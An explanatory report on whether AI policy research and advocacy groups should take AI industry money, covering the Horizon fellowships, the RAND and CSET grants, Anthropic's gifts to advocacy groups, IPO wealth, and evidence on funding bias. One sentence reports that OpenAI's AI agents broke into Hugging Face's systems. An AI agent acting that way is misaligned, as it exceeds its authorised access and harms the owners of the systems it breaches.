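# Should AI Policy Advocacy and Governance Research Accept AI Industry Funding?

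## How AI industry money reaches policy groups

Think tanks, advocacy groups and university centres that work on AI policy study how governments should handle AI, and many also press governments to act. Much of the funding available to them comes from the AI industry. Some comes directly from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some comes from the labs' founders and employees, and some from foundations that hold part of their wealth in AI shares. Critics say that this money biases the work or reduces public trust in it. Defenders say that it pays for oversight nobody else would fund, and that rules can keep the recipients independent.

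The dispute starts from a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could distort professional judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest in that company's lawsuit, however fairly the judge would rule. Likewise, a researcher can be entirely honest and still have a conflict. Whether a grant creates a conflict is therefore a separate question from whether it changed anything, and people who argue about AI funding often answer one when their critics have asked the other.

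"AI industry money" covers four kinds of support. Company money is a grant, gift or contract that an AI company itself pays for. Anthropic (2026), for instance, announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Staff money is a gift from the personal wealth of a company's founders, executives or employees. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political committee that favours AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

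Investor-linked money comes from a person or foundation that holds, or has held, a stake in an AI company. The grants of Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, are the example that has caused the most argument. In-kind support is help other than cash, such as free model access, computing credits or seconded staff. Under a programme called Claude Corps, Anthropic pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations free credits for its model Claude, according to Fortune (2026). (The hosts are nonprofits in general, with no special place for policy groups, and each also gets $10,000 in cash, which is company money.)

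This report also refers to three American legal forms. A 501(c)(3) charity, the usual form for a think tank, offers its donors a tax deduction and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby without limit and do some election work, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates.

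### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good with a given sum. Open Philanthropy's AI work focused on the chance that future systems could threaten human survival.

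A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In 2022 Open Philanthropy effectively created a nonprofit for this purpose, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and set aside nearly $3 million for its first cohort. A year later Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came to Congress directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that would handle AI bills.

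Far larger sums went to think tanks. RAND, which has advised the US government for decades, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several smaller grants.

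Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had ties to two frontier labs, which made their policy funding a question of AI industry influence as well as of a rich donor's strong opinions. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The year before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was a former roommate of her brother Dario.

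Some of these ties have since become closer. Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, went to work for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In September 2023, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, was joining the trust, and in January 2026 it added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). These are personal ties rather than funding, but they involve the same few think tanks.

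Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from, and saw "full disclosure" as the remedy.

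Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Levine said that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

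RAND's spokesman said that strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis, and described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" at Anthropic. CSET said that it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on present-day harms.

These answers are of uneven quality. Levine's point about motive answers an accusation of greed, but Stretton's complaint was structural and holds even if everyone involved has pure motives. The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it is far from conclusive. RAND's assurance is difficult to test from outside.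 In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott was circulating a proposal for AI licensing, which he said had gone to about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The timing is equally consistent with a funder influencing RAND and with a funder giving to people who already agreed with it.

Politico established that the conflict of interest existed and that a senator's constituents would have had trouble learning about it. It did not show that anyone changed a finding or a clause of a bill to please Open Philanthropy.

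### Which kind of money was it?

By the definitions above, the Horizon and RAND grants were investor-linked money, since no AI company paid for them. Press coverage often blurred this distinction. Politico quoted Stretton as saying that "[the] AI [industry]" was inserting its staffers into Congress, but the bracketed words were Politico's additions. A few days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the fellowships as Silicon Valley working on officials "quietly from the inside", then cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Google's lobbyists answer to Google, whereas a Horizon fellow was three steps removed from Anthropic, through a nonprofit, a grantmaker and a donor who owned some of its shares.

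How much the shares matter depends partly on their size and on who holds them. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. The New York Times story *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), which Matrice Jacobine excerpted on the forum LessWrong, put the stake's value in the billions and dated the transfer to early 2025. Levine, now speaking for the couple, said the aim was to keep them from profiting personally, but declined to name the nonprofit. It may or may not be Good Ventures, the foundation through which the couple has done most of its giving.

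The transfer addresses personal enrichment but does less about the grantees' financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy, so a rise in the company's value would mean more money for grants, including some for people who write about how to regulate Anthropic. Still, Moskovitz has said things that could hurt the share price. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, the Times published a statement from him saying that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

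A later Politico story described a case closer to what the critics had in mind. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, was running a "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows in Congress, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The companies' money reached congressional offices by almost the same route as Open Philanthropy's, through a respectable nonprofit that paid the fellows. Levine and Zwetsloot had both cited the AAAS as a precedent when they defended Horizon in October. That defence now looks weak, though the precedent does suggest that Horizon's method was ordinary for Washington and that objections to it would apply to other programmes too.

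### The sums in late 2026

Since 2023, when the argument was about tens of millions of dollars, company gifts to single advocacy groups have reached that size. In July 2026, Anthropic gave a second $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), for a total of $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). The group favours transparency rules for frontier labs, export controls on AI chips and targeted regulation of the nearest dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons. It opposes federal moves to override state AI laws unless Congress passes something stronger. When Anthropic made the first gift, it said these policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Anthropic supports the same policies, and a group that depended on it for $40 million would risk losing funding by adopting different ones.

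Neither gift can be used for election work, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first as help for congressional candidates against Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, since a group that backs candidates can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on the candidates. Across the industry, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, ahead of the midterm elections. That total includes donors who want opposite things from Congress. Anthropic's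 employees can also give to candidates through an ordinary political action committee, to which federal law lets each person contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

All of this is small beside the wealth that came with Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). James Pollard's Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to the filing Lichtenberg described in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*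 (2026), so at the listing price their combined stake was worth about $139 billion and the pledged share about $112 billion. Cameron put the value of employees' options and other share awards at close to another $250 billion at the same price.

Company money could grow on a similar scale. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out plans for a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, or about $75 billion at Pollard's valuation. Stockholders must approve the plan, after which the board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a 501(c)(3). Anthropic says that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving, but this doesn't rule out a grant to a think tank that studies AI regulation. The company has named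 labour-market disruption as one likely use of the fund and has said little about policy research.

A nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion. It may be worth about twice that, because Campaign Legal Center valued the whole company at close to $1 trillion.

Donors may end up giving less than they have promised. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Most of that may go to causes such as global health, but if one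 per cent went to AI policy, it would come to $370 million a year, more than three times the combined value of those two Open Philanthropy grants to CSET.

The source of the new money will also be harder to identify. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and Olson reported that early hires could get three dollars for every one they gave, so a large "staff" donation may be mostly company money. Many donors will also let someone else choose the recipients. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* named Coefficient Giving and OpenAI's foundation as the two main vehicles for the coming donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Coefficient now runs separate funds, including one for AI safety, that outside donors can join. A policy group's grant from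 such a fund could come from Moskovitz, an Anthropic engineer, or both.

This pool even funds the people labs call in to examine their failures. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of the labs was turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That slightly overstates the case for Redwood, since its grant came before either lab had listed its shares, but it looks about right as a description of where the next grants will come from.

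## The case against: biased work and lost trust

Critics of AI industry money make two different arguments, often together. The capture argument is that the money lastingly shifts research and advocacy towards the interests of the industry that the recipients should be scrutinising. The credibility argument is that a policy group loses influence when its audience distrusts its funders, even if everything it publishes is correct. Showing that a group's work is sound therefore answers only the capture argument.

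Capture occurs only if the funder has a stake in the policy outcome, the recipient depends on the funder, that dependence shifts what the recipient says, and the audience cannot correct for the shift.

### The funder's stake and the recipient's dependence

An AI company has an obvious stake in AI policy. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were stepping up their efforts to win over officials in Europe and the United States, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). An individual donor's stake can be harder to find. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) traced the AI interests of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. He was also an investor in several AI companies, including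 a contractor that builds AI for the military, and had chaired a federal commission that urged Congress to spend much more on AI.

A funder's stake in AI policy isn't enough to tell which policy it wants. In the same month as its lobbying push, OpenAI published a policy paper calling for new taxation and wider safety nets, and Anthropic gives money to a group that wants it to face more rules. Critics can answer that a rich lab gains from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which may well be true of some rules. But if supporting and opposing regulation both count as self-interest, no position a grantee takes could clear it of suspicion. To make the charge testable, critics have to say beforehand which positions they expect the money to produce.

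Institutions depend on their funders to different degrees. CSET could hardly have replaced Open Philanthropy, whereas a think tank with forty donors can lose one and carry on. So the premise that an institution depends on a particular funder is false for many large institutions, at least on paper. It is true more often than donor lists suggest, because several donors may hold shares in the same few labs.

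In-kind support creates a different sort of dependence. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) found that 87 of 100 papers sampled from a 2022 conference on language processing used a pre-trained model. Companies build nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues wrote that heavy reliance often accompanies capture, but that their numbers do not prove capture. Most policy work needs no model, but anyone who wants to test a closed one must ask its owner for access, and the owner can refuse.

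### How dependence could change the work

The crudest way for a funder to influence research is direct pressure. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and describes a clear case of such pressure in Toronto. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at a university's law faculty after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. One of the paper's closest parallels from the technology industry involves employees rather than grantees. According to leaked documents, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Direct pressure leaves evidence, so a donor who wants influence has good reason to prefer subtler methods.

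Funders can also bias research less visibly, by choosing which scientists to support. The tobacco companies had a research council, and the people who controlled its grants, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. It didn't have to change anyone's mind, because it funded scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer and left those who accepted it to look for money elsewhere.

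Funders normally support people they agree with. This becomes a problem for policy when most donors in a field share one interest, because groups with inconvenient views then stay small even if no one silences them. The usual defence, that no funder interfered with a draft, does not address this problem. A think tank can say so truthfully and still owe its size to what the funder expected it to write.

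A funder can also influence research by choosing the questions, without interfering with the conclusions. The tobacco council steered scientists towards the basic biology of cancer and away from smoking. In *The AI distraction playbook*, Mulgan (2026) accuses the dominant technology companies of similarly drawing bright people away from work on enforceable rules by setting up university centres on ethics "but never centres on governance". That may or may not be true of universities, but Anthropic has funded governance advocacy through its gifts to Public First Action.

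A little evidence suggests that companies don't crowd out awkward topics. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched almost 11,000 conference papers and found that company papers mentioned social impact at least as often as academic ones. But a search for terms can't show whether the writers asked uncomfortable questions.

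Self-censorship is even harder to document, because the evidence would be work that nobody wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has stayed largely quiet about its funders' ethical problems. They concede that the funding is not necessarily the reason, and most research institutes are quiet about most things. Medical research reviewed by Hagendorff and Meding makes it plausible that funding has this effect, since doctors who said that gifts and payments did not sway them were measurably swayed. If policy researchers are like doctors in this respect, even sincere denials of influence are very weak evidence, including those from RAND and Horizon's backers.

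Funding can also create bias through the value of AI shares. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of them each year. A regulation that cut the share price by a tenth would cost its grantees a total of $50 million a year. But a single think tank would bear only a small part of that loss, and its report on the regulation would almost certainly not move the price, so a self-interested director would gain nothing by softening it. The incentive is stronger for the foundation, which bears the whole loss and decides which groups grow. It is also stronger for any group that wants to halt AI development altogether, since success would wipe out much of its own funding. Share value therefore seems less likely to affect what individual researchers write than which groups exist in ten years.

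### What studies of AI funding have measured

Most research on technology industry funding counts researchers' ties to companies. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for funding information on 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found it for 149. Of those, 52% had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Among professors with at least one paper on AI ethics, the share was 58% (19 of 33), or 97% (32 of 33) when past jobs, internships and graduate fellowships were included.

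The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's tables show the same percentage for professors who work on AI in general (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have singled out the ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not check whether the funded professors wrote anything different from the unfunded ones.

Goldenfein and Mann (2022), in *Tech money in civil society*, followed the money to digital rights groups, the nearest older relatives of today's AI policy groups. Some of it came out of privacy lawsuits. When a class action has too many victims to pay individually, an American court can approve sending the settlement to charities that work on the same problem. One foundation that grew out of a Facebook settlement paid $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), and $100,000 each to the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation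 (EFF) and EPIC, according to Goldenfein and Mann. (EPIC is the group that later published the criticism of Schmidt, so the money evidently didn't buy silence about technology billionaires.)

Goldenfein and Mann admit that nobody can directly demonstrate a link between this money and the groups' political aims. They suggest only that the money probably encouraged certain habits of thought, such as treating privacy as individual control over data. Fortune (2012) had earlier noted that EFF and CDT both filed briefs supporting Google in two major lawsuits. But EFF is older than Google and has its own reasons to dislike strict copyright enforcement, so one would expect these briefs even if the money had changed nothing.

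The broadest recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and the funding of research and education is only one of them. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They picked the first 25 articles from a pool chosen for its focus on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits, and 11 of these contained no instances of capture.

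Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set. That much initial disagreement is a reason to treat 249 as a rough figure. Birhane and colleagues call the work descriptive and make no claim about whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The list is a useful checklist of where to look, but it can't show how often grants bias a think tank's advice.

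*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the best numbers on dependence. It covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which labs describe how they tested a new model. The labs ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators were a small, recurring group, and some took money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. This paper also measures only ties, but they matter more than usual here because an evaluator with so few possible funders would struggle to replace one. Critics have raised the same worry about dependence at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

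A study could settle the argument by following AI policy groups over time and comparing the positions of those that took industry money with those of similar groups that refused it, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. The paper tested the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical material, and found little support for it in the comments alone. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many.

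This is mildly reassuring about the supply of evidence. But Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, so think tanks with and without an OpenAI grant fall into the same category. They also did not record which policies each comment supported.

### Drug trials, where researchers measured the bias

Medicine, unlike AI policy, has comparisons of industry-funded research with other research. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor, that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported. If 50 of every 100 independent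 studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers addressed this.

Part of the gap could arise without any distortion, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way.

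*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that industry-sponsored animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, measured smaller benefits than other studies did. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, perhaps because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate animal data. Yet the industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the statin (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 others), though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The share of funding that comes from industry may also matter. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding.

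The medical evidence carries over only partly to AI policy. The figure of 1.27 certainly doesn't, because a drug company wants one thing from a trial, whereas an AI company's wishes about regulation are various and sometimes unknown. The evidence also concerns the manufacturer's own money, so it bears most directly on company money and much less on a grant from a foundation that owns shares. The ways in which a sponsor can affect a study do carry over. As the University of Sydney (2017) summarised, a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design and analyse the study, choose which results to report and word the conclusions. A policy paper consists largely of framing and conclusions, and it seldom has a control group or a protocol fixed in advance, so its writers have more room for unconscious bias than a trial's investigators do.

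### Whether readers can correct for the bias

Even a biased paper does little harm if its readers adjust for the bias. People in Washington are used to doing this. Congressional staff hear from both sides, opponents look for each other's mistakes, and everyone assumes that a think tank has donors. This is the best objection to the capture argument as a whole, and it probably holds in high-profile public disputes where each side can pay for its own experts.

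It works less well for slower technical research. The bias that Lundh and colleagues found did not show up in the standard checks reviewers use to judge a trial's quality. If experts with a published method can't detect this bias, a Senate aide reading a 40-page report on model licensing is unlikely to spot it.

Readers also need to know about the funding. In the machine-learning papers that Hagendorff and Meding searched, between 15% and 20% of the purely academic ones acknowledged a company's support, but only three papers in the whole collection included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The press could report undisclosed funding, but it now takes AI money too. According to Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, OpenAI has given at least $25 million to American newsrooms in the last few years, making it the largest corporate supporter of journalism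 in the country.

### When the audience stops listening

The credibility argument concerns only whether people who matter will discount a group's work on sight, and press coverage in 2026 encouraged them to do so. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) ran in the Washington Examiner on 17 September, and the quotation marks around "independent" imply that the groups are not. Eight days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Someone who read only one of these headlines would have a reason to set the groups' findings aside, whether or not the findings were right.

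In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes how model evaluations could lose politicians' trust. Labs decide which alarming results to feature in their system cards, and those results can also advertise how powerful the product is. The more an evaluation looks like part of a lab's publicity, the less politicians will trust it as a basis for policy. Evaluators would then lose influence, though Leicht grants that they are only partly to blame.

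Nobody knows how large such losses are. The coverage shows that editors think AI funding makes a good story, but it isn't evidence that legislators dismiss reports because of who paid for them. And a group can't escape suspicion simply by turning donors away. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, argues that a newsroom that bans certain donors invites doubt about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse everyone it hasn't banned. Policy groups that write about particular labs would have much the same problem.

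Interested parties also use suspicion about funding to attack research they dislike, which is another reason not to give it too much weight. When the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, published work critical of Google, Google questioned the work on the sole ground that Oracle, a company with an incentive to hurt Google, funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony of Google agreeing with them that funding warps research. But the episode also shows that whoever makes this charge can avoid answering the research itself. Almost anyone is open to the charge, including the Dublin laboratory that led the study of 27 capture mechanisms. It takes money from Luminate and another organisation in the Omidyar Group, whose wealth comes from the founder of eBay. Birhane and colleagues disclose this funding in their acknowledgements, and it is no reason to doubt their list of mechanisms.

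The accusations also contradict each other. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding public debate with possible future dangers. Opponents of regulation argue instead that the same warnings build support for rules that only the biggest labs can afford. A grant for research on catastrophic risk can't easily serve both purposes, so at least one set of critics must be wrong about any given grant. Both accusations still hurt the group that took the money, because each drives away different readers.

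## The case for accepting the money

Some defenders of AI industry money, such as Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine, have denied that it creates a conflict of interest. Others concede the conflict and make stronger arguments, either that refusing the money would do more harm or that critics have misjudged the donors.

### Work that would otherwise not exist

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the Horizon fellowships, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon to donors, says that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is much lower. Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows. Everyone who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service, though this is less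 impressive given that people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably wanted to work in policy anyway. But the shortage of experts in government is hard to dispute, and Politico found that Open Philanthropy's critics acknowledged it too.

Governments could pay for the expertise instead. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to set up a new expert agency. It would need no donors, but it can't help a committee drafting a bill now. Public salaries also might not change who does the work. In 2023, according to Politico, researchers affiliated with effective altruism already dominated the British government's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

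A harder objection to answer is that lawmakers' attention is scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress gives a technology issue "one shot" and then moves on. If so, money for work on catastrophic risk takes attention away from bias and privacy. Groups worried about those problems, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that Open Philanthropy's network far outmatched them. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk, but a Senate committee is less able to do so. The money adds expertise, but it may not be the expertise Congress needs most.

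### Donors who fund rules for themselves

When Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action, it denied that the group's policies were meant to hold back smaller developers. When it made the second, it said that governments should be able to verify labs' safety claims, fine them and ultimately block dangerous models. A company that pays for such a campaign does not seem to be seeking lenient regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a model's release, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one.

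People already disagreed in 2023 about whether such rules hurt the donor. That year, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. Levine told Politico that rules on frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and so help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Raji disagreed, saying that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it "concentrates existing monopolies". OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

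Levine and Raji seem to have had different laws in mind. Levine's claim holds if the law exempts small developers, and Raji's holds if everyone who wants to build a powerful model needs permission. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is specific enough to test both claims. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, few companies meet that threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a normal research budget would be exempt, as Levine predicted.

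Levine is right about start-ups, but Raji's worry still applies to companies just above the threshold, which are the closest to catching up with the leaders. If compliance cost $25 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 5% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but about 0.1% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

Anthropic also favours rules that would burden it very little, such as tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban whatever makes such models good. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say that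 even a slowdown that applied to the labs themselves could entrench them, because many smaller firms are still trying to catch up.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it, which seems right. Anthropic's gifts are decent evidence that it is sincere about the rules that would bind it, but they are no reason to trust its views on open-weight models.

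### Donors are not their companies

Dustin Moskovitz promised to give away any returns from his investment in Anthropic. He also told Politico that the investment had the same purpose as his philanthropy, which was to make AI safer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic and DeepMind for a similar reason. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but by April 2023 he thought he had failed, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

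Tallinn still defends a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so they would not be slowed down if he stayed out. He also gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when the shares should be worth most. He accepts that shares in a private company can be hard to sell in time and that an investment can look like an endorsement.

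Employees can separate their financial interests from their company's by giving shares away. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The founders' 80% pledge is weaker because the company's share prospectus describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. Until the founders act on it, they have the same financial interest as any other shareholder.

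Even a binding pledge would leave donors with a reason to protect the company, since its growth gives them more influence over a field with few other funders.

This influence may persist even when thousands of employees give separately. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, whom Transformer quoted, predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Other effective altruists have argued that Anthropic's employees make similar choices without coordinating, because they share an employer, many of the same friends and often the same advisers on giving. On this view, those choices add up, so groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business grow faster than groups that want to stop it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's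 interests", though Coefficient may have had other reasons to turn it down.

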